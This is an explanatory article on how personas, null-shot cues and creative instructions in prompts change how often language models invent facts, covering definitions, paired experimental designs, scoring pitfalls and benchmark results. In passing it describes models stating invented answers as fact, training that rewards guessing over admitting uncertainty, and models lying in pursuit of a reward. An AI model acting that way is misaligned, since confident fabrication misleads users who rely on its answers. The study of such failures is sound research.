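# Prompt framing and confabulation in language models: personas, null-shot cues and creative instructions

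## What confabulation is and what counts as prompt framing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. They sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that nothing in their input supports. Most researchers call this hallucination, though some prefer confabulation. Prompt framing means adding words to a prompt that change the role, presuppositions or style of the task without changing the question. Telling the model to act as a historian, referring it to examples that do not exist, and asking it to be creative are all forms of framing.

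One example is the question "What was William Shakespeare's occupation in 1587?" No surviving record shows what it was, and hardly any documents mention him between 1585 and 1592. The replies in the table were not produced by a model, but they illustrate the kind of difference at issue.

| Words added to the question | Illustrative reply |
|---|---|
| None | No surviving record shows what he did for a living that year. |
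| "You are a distinguished historian of Elizabethan England." | In 1587 Shakespeare was a clerk to a Stratford attorney, copying deeds and leases. |
| "Use the examples in the section above." (The prompt has no such section.) | Going by the examples, the answer is: glover. |
| "Be as original and creative as you can." | He mended costumes for a company of travelling players by day and rewrote their worst speeches by night. |

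The reply to the bare question is an abstention that points out what is missing. The clerk and the glover are inventions stated as fact. The costume-mender is harder to classify, since a reader who asked for originality may well take him for fiction. A real model might abstain in all four rows or invent in all four, and in either case the framing would have changed nothing. Testing the effect of framing therefore requires a plain baseline, in which the same model answers the same question with the same settings but without the added words.

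A persona prompt assigns the model an identity. A null-shot cue tells the model to use an examples section that the prompt does not contain. It is one kind of missing-input cue, which presupposes an image, file or fact that nobody supplied or that does not exist. A divergent-thinking instruction asks for many, varied or original answers. In practice, prompts often combine these with permission to invent. For instance, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, gave models a historian's role and advised them to "commit confidently to bold, creative inference" when uncertain, so the results cannot be attributed to the role alone.

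A system prompt, usually written by the developer, gives instructions that apply to a whole conversation, while the user instruction is the request itself. Persona prompts mostly go in the system prompt and null-shot cues in the user instruction. Zero-shot prompting gives the model a task without worked examples, and few-shot prompting includes a few before the question. A null-shot cue is a form of zero-shot prompting because it provides no examples, although it is worded as if it did.

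Sampling temperature controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. If the model gives candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, the token's probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Two candidates with probabilities of 80% and 20% at *T* = 1 become about 94% and 6% at *T* = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at *T* = 2. Near zero, the model always picks the top candidate, which engineers call greedy or deterministic decoding. At higher settings, the token chosen depends on a random seed, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

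### Conflict with the world and conflict with the text

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that researchers often define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but that the word is also used for a vast array of other failures. It therefore covers two different standards, faithfulness to a supplied text and truth about the world. Suppose a model summarizes a report that dates a factory fire to 1911. A summary that gives the date as 1912 is unfaithful to the report, even if the report is wrong and the fire did happen in 1912.

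Surveys also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source cannot confirm. Framing experiments involve different kinds of hallucination. A history question asked under a persona usually comes with no source, so the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. A detailed description of a photograph that nobody attached is unsupported, even though it contradicts no source or checkable fact. A usable definition of hallucination therefore has to cover output that is false or unsupported by the material the model received.

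Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) read 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Any factual error counted as a hallucination in 40% of the papers, only a confident or plausible error in 35%, unfaithfulness to a supplied text in 21%, and inconsistency within a response in 4%.

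The difference between "any error" and "confident error" matters a lot for framing. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to a plain question but gives a wrong name when assigned the role of a historian. An accuracy score counts both replies as wrong and shows no change, although only the wrong name would mislead anyone. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty and four reported having done so in their own work.

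### Why some authors prefer "confabulation"

The term "confabulation" comes from clinical medicine, where Korsakoff first described it in amnesic patients, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can have four children, he sincerely replies that they are adopted.

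Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" when describing language models. "Hallucination" suggests a false perception, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argued for changing the metaphor, partly because it implies that a model has sensory experiences. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness and doesn't suggest malice. They also point out that healthy people confabulate when they reconstruct a story they only half remember.

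Confabulation is a term borrowed from psychiatry, and the borrowing can mislead. Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which comes in response to a direct question. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024), the preprint that introduced null-shot cues, likens its cue to the provoked kind and suggests that models "may honestly believe" in the missing examples section. The comparison fits the situation, since the model is asked a question and fills in missing information with something plausible, but nothing in the outputs supports the claim about belief. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* is more careful, limiting the similarity to observable behaviour and treating the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different.

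### Is false text more like a story?

Sui and colleagues define confabulation as a "narrative impulse to schematize the information at hand into self-consistent stories", even when details are lacking. They predicted that hallucinated text would be more story-like than true text.

To test this, they took three existing collections of dialogue in which each response was already labeled as hallucinated or truthful. They scored every response with ELECTRA-large, a language model they had trained further on Reddit posts to distinguish stories from non-stories. The narrativity score was the classifier's probability, from 0 to 1, that the response was a story. This score measures how much a response resembles a story. They used truthful responses as the baseline and had no plain-prompt condition.

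| Collection | Source of the responses | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models such as GPT-2 | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (the false responses) | 0.655 | n/a | 0.638 |

Hallucinated text has the highest mean in all three datasets. Its mean exceeds that of truthful text by about half a standard deviation in FaithDial and BEGIN, but by only about a tenth of one in HaluEval. At HaluEval's 75th percentile, truthful responses score higher than hallucinated ones (0.768 versus 0.759).

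A logistic regression also tied narrativity to the hallucination label, with a coefficient of 0.631 and an intercept of 0.368. With those values, raising a response's score from 0.5 to 0.6 moves its predicted chance of carrying the label from roughly 66% to 68%. The result is statistically significant, but with 43,842 observations a small effect easily is. (The paper describes this regression as covering FaithDial and BEGIN; the number of observations equals all three collections together.)

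The sources of the text are a bigger worry than the size of the effect. People wrote the FaithDial responses, so its "hallucinations" are human inventions. HaluEval's builders instructed ChatGPT to write plausible false answers, as Sui and colleagues mention in their 2025 study. Neither dataset samples the errors a model makes without being told to.

The 2024 paper also reports that more story-like responses score higher on an automatic measure of coherence. That regression has a pseudo-R² of 0.004, so narrativity accounts for very little of the variation, and Sui and colleagues decline to claim that it drives coherence. Their finding gives some reason to suspect that asking a model for a story will also produce invented content, but they did not test this because they did not vary any prompt.

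### Two incompatible definitions

Two other groups have given "confabulation" technical definitions that are almost mutually exclusive, though Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author on both papers.

Farquhar and colleagues reserve the word "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions are identical. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They think these have other causes. A detector that looks for variation between samples will also miss them, and Farquhar said in the University of Oxford (2024)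 announcement that "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Kim and colleagues use the same word only for errors that persist. They ask a model a question in its original form and then under a set of test conditions: paraphrases that add no hints, different answering instructions, and different decoding settings, such as temperature. When the original answer is wrong, they give the question one of three labels.

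- Confabulation: every reply under every condition is wrong, and none expresses uncertainty.
- Semantic illusion: at least one condition yields the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no reply is correct, but at least one contains an admission such as "I don't know". Kim and colleagues do not count this as hallucination at all.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. In a language model, the equivalent is an error on a question it can answer correctly when the wording changes. A confabulation suggests instead that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it, and that rewording will not help. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in its clinical sense, in which missing memory produces the false account.

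The table applies both definitions to some patterns of behaviour, including two that might appear in a framing experiment. In it, the plain question counts as the original form and the framing counts as another answering instruction. This extends the work of Kim and colleagues, who did not test personas or null-shot cues.

| Pattern | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, correct in some later samples | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
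| A different wrong answer each time, always confident | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer under every wording and setting | Not confabulation | Confabulation |
| Correct when plain, the same wrong answer every time under a persona | Not confabulation | Not a hallucination, because the original reply is correct |
| "I don't know" when plain, an invented answer under a persona | Confabulation only if the answer varies between samples | Expressed uncertainty |

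Errors caused by framing would fall in the last two rows, but the definition by persistence excludes both. An error that disappears when someone deletes the words "You are a historian" is not persistent. The definition by arbitrariness works slightly better, but it still excludes cases where a persona produces the same false answer on every run, and under deterministic decoding there is no variation between samples to detect.

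Kim and colleagues labelled the wrong answers that two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, gave to factual questions with no supplied text. When the instructions requested only an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions counted as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction containing the sentence "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the shares became 4% and 32%. One admission of uncertainty under one condition is enough to relabel a question, so the 32% is not an abstention rate. Still, for most of the questions first counted as confabulations, wording that invited the model to abstain could prevent a confident error at least once. Framing that encourages guessing has the opposite effect.

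The older, looser sense is therefore the practical one for studying framing. From here on, confabulation means invented content that fills a gap with a plausible, coherent account presented as fact, except where a named source defines it otherwise. This definition covers what a reply asserts, whether the cause was the model's ignorance, the seed or the prompt, so researchers can test for the cause by experiment. However, they can't tell from a single false reply whether the model filled a gap or reproduced an error from its training data, and someone has to judge what counts as invented, reply by reply or claim by claim.

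## How invented content is counted against a plain prompt

Models invent answers under plain prompts too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites hallucination rates between 22% and 94% for 26 leading models on one benchmark. A false answer from a model playing a historian is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the role caused it.

### The paired design

In a paired design, researchers put every question to the model twice.

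1. They write the questions and fix the scoring rules before running anything.
2. They ask each question plainly and record the replies.
3. They ask the same questions again, using the same version of the model with the same temperature, length limit and tools, and add only the framing words.
4. They score both sets of replies by the same rules, ideally without knowing which prompt produced which reply.
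5. They subtract one invention rate from the other.

With *N* questions, the calculation is

effect = (inventions with framing ÷ *N*) − (inventions without framing ÷ *N*)

A positive number means that the framing raised the invention rate. Skipping step 2, as some earlier persona studies did, leaves nothing to subtract.

Asking the same questions with both prompts cancels out differences in question difficulty. Random variation from sampling doesn't cancel as neatly, so at temperatures above zero researchers need several runs per question. It also helps to compare runs of the plain prompt that use different seeds, to measure how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same.

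### Correct, wrong and abstained

In a hypothetical example, researchers ask a model 200 questions, first plainly and then with a framing, and sort the replies into three groups.

| | Plain | Framed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 120 (60%) | 124 (62%) |
| Wrong | 30 (15%) | 60 (30%) |
| Abstained | 50 (25%) | 16 (8%) |

With the framing, the share of wrong answers doubled, an effect of +15 percentage points as defined above. The model abstained 34 fewer times, giving a net increase of 4 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Measuring only accuracy would make the framing look slightly helpful.

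Counting abstentions as errors is just as misleading. The plain prompt then has 80 failures and the framed prompt 76, so the framing seems to reduce error.

Accuracy-only scoring is common, and it affects more than framing experiments. OpenAI argued in a September 2025 paper that standard training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty (discussed in Storchan, 2026, *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*). Some newer benchmarks penalize wrong answers. One, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Simply subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage correct gives the plain prompt in the example a score of 45 and the framed prompt 32.

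The result also depends on the choice of denominator. Among the questions the model attempted, 20% of its answers were wrong with the plain prompt (30 of 150) and 33% with the framed one (60 of 184). The share of all questions that received a false answer also rose, but one measure can rise without the other. If a framing turned 25 of the abstentions into 20 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, the error rate among attempts would stay at 20%, while the share of all questions that received a false answer would rise from 15% to 17.5%. The error rate among attempts describes how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. The invention rate used here is the share of all questions, which describes how often a user meets an invention.

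### Testing whether the difference is chance

Because every question has two results, the 200 questions also fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Wrong when framed | Not wrong when framed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when plain | 24 | 6 |
| Not wrong when plain | 36 | 134 |

McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 158 questions that came out the same way both times. If the framing made no difference, the other 42 should split about evenly. They split 36 to 6, and the statistic is

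(36 − 6)² ÷ (36 + 6) = 900 ÷ 42 ≈ 21.4

By chance alone, this statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty, and 21.4 less than once in 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is roughly 9 to 21 points. Treating the replies as two unrelated groups of 200 would have given a corresponding statistic of only 12.9, so pairing makes real effects easier to detect.

### Four ways to score a reply

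All of this assumes that someone can recognize invented content. Researchers mostly use one of four methods, and each produces different errors.

Fixed-answer questions have a short correct answer, so a program can mark them, but the program may be too rigid. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 rewordings of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they first scored the open model Gemma 2 by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another model read the replies and compared them with the correct answer, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the range under this second method as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a deviation across 12 wordings; 0.017 would fit.) A careless framing study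 could have reported the 65-point swing as an effect of its prompt. On mathematics problems, however, where the program could recognize equivalent expressions, Hua and colleagues found its marking about as stable as the model judge's.

A reference answer also does little to catch inventions that go beyond it. A judge prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) counts claims as hallucinations only if they contradict the reference or themselves, or get a specific verifiable detail wrong. It excludes vague wrong answers and material merely absent from the reference. These rules are sensible for ordinary trivia, but the claim that Shakespeare was an attorney's clerk would probably pass, since no record exists to contradict it.

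**Checking long text claim by claim.** The scorer splits a reply into separate claims and checks each one. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus asked about thirty models for a biography of himself, a little-known software researcher, and marked the false statements from his own knowledge. Most scorers have to rely on sources, so they must check both whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark that measures the two separately. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 web search cut its rate of reference errors on research questions from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of unsupported content fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. Checking only whether the cited papers existed would have missed most of the unsupported content.

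One way to count invented content is to ask about things that don't exist. If researchers make up a painting and ask which museum holds it, any museum the model names is an invented answer. Scoring is easy and needs no answer key. The researchers have to be sure that the thing doesn't exist, and they also need some questions about real things, because otherwise a model that always abstains would get a perfect score. The bigger limitation is that the question falsely presupposes that the thing exists. The "plain" prompt is therefore already a missing-input cue, and the experiment measures what further framing adds to it.

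Replies to such questions also vary in how far they commit to an invention. *Tone Matters* (2026), which asks about things absent from images, uses a five-level scale from refusal to fully committed fabrication, with uncertain or fragmentary inventions in the middle. A yes-or-no count has to class each of those middle cases as fabrication or not, so a framing that only makes a model sound surer could raise the count.

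**Ratings by another model.** A model can judge thousands of replies, but accuracy varies widely between judges. Monperrus gave five models a list of known false statements about him and asked which ones each biography contained. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of a judge's flags that were correct with the share of falsehoods it found, ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. No judge could detect an invention that was not on the list.

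It is tempting to think that a judge's errors cancel because it scores both conditions. They don't, quite. If a judge catches a share *s* of the inventions and wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound replies, then

measured effect = (*s* − *f*) × true effect

With a judge at *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the true 15-point effect in the example measures about 11 points. The formula also assumes that *s* is the same in both conditions. If the judge catches 80% of inventions in plain replies but only 50% in framed replies, perhaps because the inventions in framed replies are more polished or aren't on its list, the measured effect falls to about 2 points.

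The wording of the judge's prompt also matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two prompts with the same meaning on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. The sample is tiny, and these judges were choosing between responses rather than looking for invented content. Still, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured judge prompt as effectively a new measuring instrument, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that anyone who uses a judge to remove sensitivity to wording should measure how much sensitivity the judge adds. At a minimum, researchers should use the same judge prompt for both conditions and check a sample from each by hand.

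In 2025, Sui and colleagues scored how close a reply came to a hidden true event. That differs from all the methods above, because a reply can come close and still be invented.

### Other things that change with the prompt

Reply length is probably the most common confound. In the biography test, GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest reply and made no false statements, while gpt-oss-20b wrote one eight times as long and made at least ten. Length alone may explain some of that gap. If every claim independently had a 10% chance of being false, a reply with 10 claims would contain at least one falsehood 65% of the time, and a reply with 30 claims would do so 96% of the time, even though the model was equally reliable in both. Researchers should report the number of claims, the share that are false and the share of replies with any false claim. Forcing both replies to the same length is a less attractive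 fix because a length instruction can change what a model invents.

The scoring program also fails on some replies. A model told to speak as an Elizabethan may give the right option in ornate prose, and a program looking for "Answer: B" will mark it wrong. Evaluators should put unparseable replies in a separate category, count them for each condition, and have a person read them.

Ordinary rewording also changes answers. Human annotators working with Hua and colleagues checked answers to 300 questions under all 12 rewordings. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On the other 27%, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was correct, even though none was meant to change the task. Average accuracy hardly moved because gains and losses largely offset each other. Since almost any edit will change some answers, evidence of a persona's effect requires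 changes that go mostly in one direction, like the 36 against 6 in the example.

Some baseline prompts aren't plain. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares prompts meant to induce hallucination with "neutral" ones, but one of the neutral prompts tells the model to provide only details it can verify, so the measured difference includes any hallucination that instruction prevents. *HACK* (2025) repeated its analysis with several prompts and 50 paraphrases of one of them, and found similar patterns throughout. But the paraphrased prompt asks a "knowledgeable assistant" for factually accurate answers, which is also a mild framing.

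Finally, many prompts combine several instructions. *Point of Order* (2025) shows one way to separate their effects, by comparing a full system prompt with five versions that each omit some or all of it, though it measures how faithfully the model imitates a speaker, not how much it invents. For a persona combined with permission to invent, four conditions are enough. Suppose the invention rate is 15% with neither, 17% with only the persona, 28% with only the permission and 38% with both. The persona alone adds 2 percentage points and the permission alone adds 13. Together they add 23, so 8 points come from the combination. A study that ran only the first and last conditions might well attribute all 23 points to the persona.

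### Neutral text and paraphrases

A persona prompt also makes the input longer, and extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever its content. A third condition controls for this by replacing the framing with neutral text of the same length.

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested simulated financial agents by repeating, at every step, either the agent's instructions or a passage of regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. With the boilerplate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved much as it did with no repetition, though the small difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041).

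Neutral text had a larger effect in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about a persona and measured what they call a protection gap, which concerns claims that people of the persona's era believed. The gap was 0.88 with these facts and 0.33 or 0.36 with unrelated questions and answers of similar length, so about two-fifths of the apparent persona effect appeared without any persona. Neither study counted inventions, but both give good reason to compare a framing with neutral text as well as with no added text.

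An experiment that compares one neutral text with one persona sentence tests only two wordings. A better experiment uses several paraphrases of each and checks whether the amount of invented content differs more between the framed and neutral versions than among the neutral versions.

### The Phare benchmark

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, came fairly close to this design in *Phare* (2025). They evaluated 17 models in English, French and Spanish, changing a line of the system prompt in one comparison and the tone of the user's message in another.

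| Framing | Baseline | Material | Models with a significant drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt asks for a concise answer | Neutral system prompt, or none | Questions based on satirical articles | 11 of 17 | 20% |
| User sounds confident or very confident | User sounds unsure | False or controversial claims | 10 of 17 | 15% |

The comparison of system prompts is the cleaner one, because the concise prompts were mostly the neutral prompts plus a request for brevity. There were four neutral prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and four concise ones. One prompt in each set described the model as an expert at answering questions.

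The score was the share of replies that resisted the satire, as judged by a majority of three models. When the premise was absurd, as in a question about the name of the first canine president of the United States, a model failed by giving any name as fact. When the question was reasonable and the absurdity was in the satirical answer, a model failed only by repeating that answer, so a different invention passed. The drop in the score therefore doesn't exactly measure the rise in the invention rate.

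Le Jeune and colleagues checked whether their judges favoured longer answers by reviewing 50 judgements with the concise instruction and 50 without. They found three errors in each group, which is some evidence against this bias, although samples of 50 could miss a moderate difference. Overall, the judges agreed with human reviewers on about 95% of the misinformation replies.

The statistical test was unpaired, and for most models it treated 446 concise replies and 430 neutral ones as separate groups. Where the same questions appeared in both groups, a paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so 11 of 17 may be an undercount.

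The results for tone are harder to interpret because the prompts differed in more than confidence. "Could it be true that..." asks a question, whereas one of the very confident templates only put "You know," before the claim. Others added an authority by citing a clever teacher or friends who were research scientists. The baseline was an unsure user rather than a neutral one, and the judges had instructions to mark refusals as correct. It is fair to conclude that many models push back less against the very confident prompts, but not that confidence alone is responsible.

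Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that brevity hurts because rebutting a false premise takes more words than going along with it. This is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it. The Decoder reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were largely stable under concise prompts and that GPT-4o mini was badly affected. But in the paper's own tests, the first three changed significantly and GPT-4o mini did not.

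These figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, extended the benchmark to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and reported that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Models that reason at length before answering were better at rejecting explicit false claims, but no better at handling leading questions or subtle false premises. Berenstein gives no separate results for concise prompts or user tone, and V2 was still the latest update on the project's funding page, Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark*, in June 2026. It is therefore unknown whether asking for brevity still reduces current models' accuracy as much.

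## Six prompts compared on gaps in historical timelines

Experiments on personas, null-shot cues and creative instructions are hard to compare because they usually differ in their questions, models and scoring. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 18 models the same questions with a plain prompt and with six different additions, including two historian personas, a null-shot cue and a request to be clever and original. They first released the study in November 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

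Archives hold little about many people, such as enslaved women, because the institutions that kept the records had no interest in preserving their stories. The scholar Saidiya Hartman responds with what she calls critical fabulation, storytelling that speculates about such lives but stays within the surviving evidence. Sui and colleagues wanted language models to invent candidates for missing events, and asked whether this could help. For their purposes, a good prompt leads a model to invent events close to what really happened.

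### The task

Each question is a short timeline of one person's life with one event removed. The following example is made up.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1931 | A church organist in Memphis begins giving piano lessons to local children. |
| 1938 | (missing) |
| 1946 | She records an album of spirituals with her former pupils. |

Under the plain prompt, the model must give "the exact missing event summary" in one concise sentence, with no additional commentary. The input includes the date of the missing event and the rest of the timeline. In half of the runs, it also includes the type of event as a hint: an action, a relationship, an observation, a belief or opinion, or a job or position.

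The true events come from the Black Writing and Thought Collection, a digital archive of 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. It includes letters, speeches, interviews and trial transcripts. Much of it had appeared in print, but a sizable part had never circulated widely.

A model that had read these documents in training could recall the missing event instead of inventing one. Sui and colleagues could check for this only in OLMo-2, a family of four models whose training data is public. They searched that data for every sentence in the archive and discarded the 4,499 documents with at least 100 matches. They also dropped folktales, stories and anything not in English. From the remaining documents they collected names that were rare in the archive and appeared fewer than 100 times in the training data. This left 322 people, and 156 after they removed those with only trivial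 mentions.

As a further check, they gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of each of 1,000 documents and compared its continuations with the real ones. The average similarity was 0.301 for documents they had marked as seen and 0.278 for the rest. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it is in the direction expected from memorization.

The audit makes memorization unlikely but doesn't rule it out. An exact search misses paraphrases, and a person with 99 mentions in the training data still counts as unseen. The other 14 models had no audit. OLMo-2 did about as well as models of similar general ability, so there is no sign that the others had a large advantage from memory. However, those comparisons left out GPT-5-chat, which had the highest scores.

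OpenAI's o3 model wrote the timelines from the documents, using one sentence of at most 30 words per event. Three annotators checked 30 of the timelines and found 98.3% of the events correct, although only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events. A typical timeline has six events, so each model answered roughly a thousand questions per prompt. At that sample size, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points, so a change of a point or two in a single model could be due to chance.

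The models seem to use the surrounding events. When Sui and colleagues hid two or three neighbouring events at once, the replies were further from the truth.

### When a reply counts as correct

A program scored the replies using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The program counted a reply as correct if the cosine similarity between the reply's list and the true event's list was at least 73.13, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

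To choose that threshold, Sui and colleagues had one annotator read replies for 30 timelines and mark each one as similar to the true event or different from it. They kept the threshold that best reproduced those marks, which had a macro-F1 of 0.805. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for detecting similar and different replies, and a perfect score is 1.

That figure probably makes the threshold look slightly better than it is, since they calculated it from the same replies they used to choose the threshold. A bigger problem for comparing prompts is that all of those replies came from OLMo-2-32B with the plain prompt. If a persona changes the length or style of the replies, the threshold may produce more errors, or different ones, and part of the measured effect would then come from the scoring.

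The annotator's instructions allowed minor differences in detail as long as the gist was right. The embedding model probably has a similar tolerance. According to *Social Story Frames* (2025), its developers trained it on retellings of the same story, so it is likely to emphasize overlap in plot. Suppose the organist in the example above founded a youth choir at her church in 1938. A reply that said she founded one at a local school would probably pass, even though the school is invented.

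### The six prompts

| Name used here | What it adds to the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Confabulation | A system prompt built from a definition of confabulation |
| Null-shot | A line telling the model to consult a source document that the prompt does not contain |
| Historian | A historian's role, with permission to invent |
| Discussion | Another historian's role, also with permission to invent |
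| False answer | An order to write a plausible answer that is factually incorrect |
| Clever | A request for something "clever, humorous, original, compelling, or interesting" |

All six prompts adapt earlier work. The confabulation prompt uses the definition that Sui and colleagues proposed in 2024, and the null-shot line follows the work that introduced such cues. The historian prompt is based on Battle and Gollapudi's (2024) method for generating prompts automatically.

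The discussion prompt takes its name from *LLM Discussion* (2024), which assigned models roles to make their answers more creative. The appendix to *Critical Confabulation* mentions a futurist in connection with this prompt, but the prompt as printed describes only a historian. In *LLM Discussion*, "Futurist" is a separate role with its own results. The discussion scores are therefore evidence about a historian persona, not a futurist one.

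**The order to give a false answer** changed the most in adaptation. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, wrote the original to produce test material for programs that detect hallucinations. Their prompt gave ChatGPT a question, some background knowledge and the right answer, and asked for a wrong answer that sounded plausible. It listed four ways to go wrong:

- contradict the background knowledge, or add information that it does not contain;
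- misunderstand the question;
- answer too generally or too specifically;
- reason incorrectly from the background knowledge.

Each came with worked examples. In one, the question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the sample wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70. The prompt also said the wrong answer could be at most about five words longer than the right one. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers for each question, one from the complete instructions and one after receiving them piece by piece in a conversation. It then picked the more plausible one.

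This prompt makes near misses easy, because a model given the answer "Highway 60" can change one digit and leave everything else alone. The version in *Critical Confabulation* omits the right answer, the four methods and the examples, so the model has to avoid a true event without being told what it is. At best, it can infer what probably happened and write something else.

*HaluEval* also doesn't show that the original prompt raises the invention rate. All 30,000 of its generated samples are false by design, and there is no plain condition to compare them with. Li and colleagues separately had people label 5,000 of ChatGPT's replies to ordinary requests, and 19.5% contained a hallucination. But they chose those requests because ChatGPT's answers to them varied the most, and they didn't use them for the generated samples.

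### Results

The table gives the percentage of replies that counted as correct, without the event-type hint.

| Model | Plain | Null-shot | Confabulation | Discussion | Historian | Clever | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 24.7 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.2 | 22.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.7 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 20.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 37.1 | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 44.7 | 37.8 | 31.0 |
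| OLMo-2-32B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 40.4 | 32.5 | 37.3 | 34.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0 | 43.8 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.2 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.6 | 47.9 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 55.0 | 41.6 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-0725 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 40.7 | 47.3 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.8 | 40.6 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 34.2 |
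| Mistral-Small-24B | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 38.1 | 45.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.6 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 44.4 | 2.2 | 37.2 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 40.1 | 39.4 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 5.0 | 36.5 | 21.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 38.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 42.2 | 39.8 | 39.9 | 19.2 |
| Phi-4 | 44.2 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 45.8 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 | 21.8 |
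| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 51.5 | 35.9 |

The scoring program could not parse the Gemma 2 replies under the historian prompt, so the two scores do not measure closeness.

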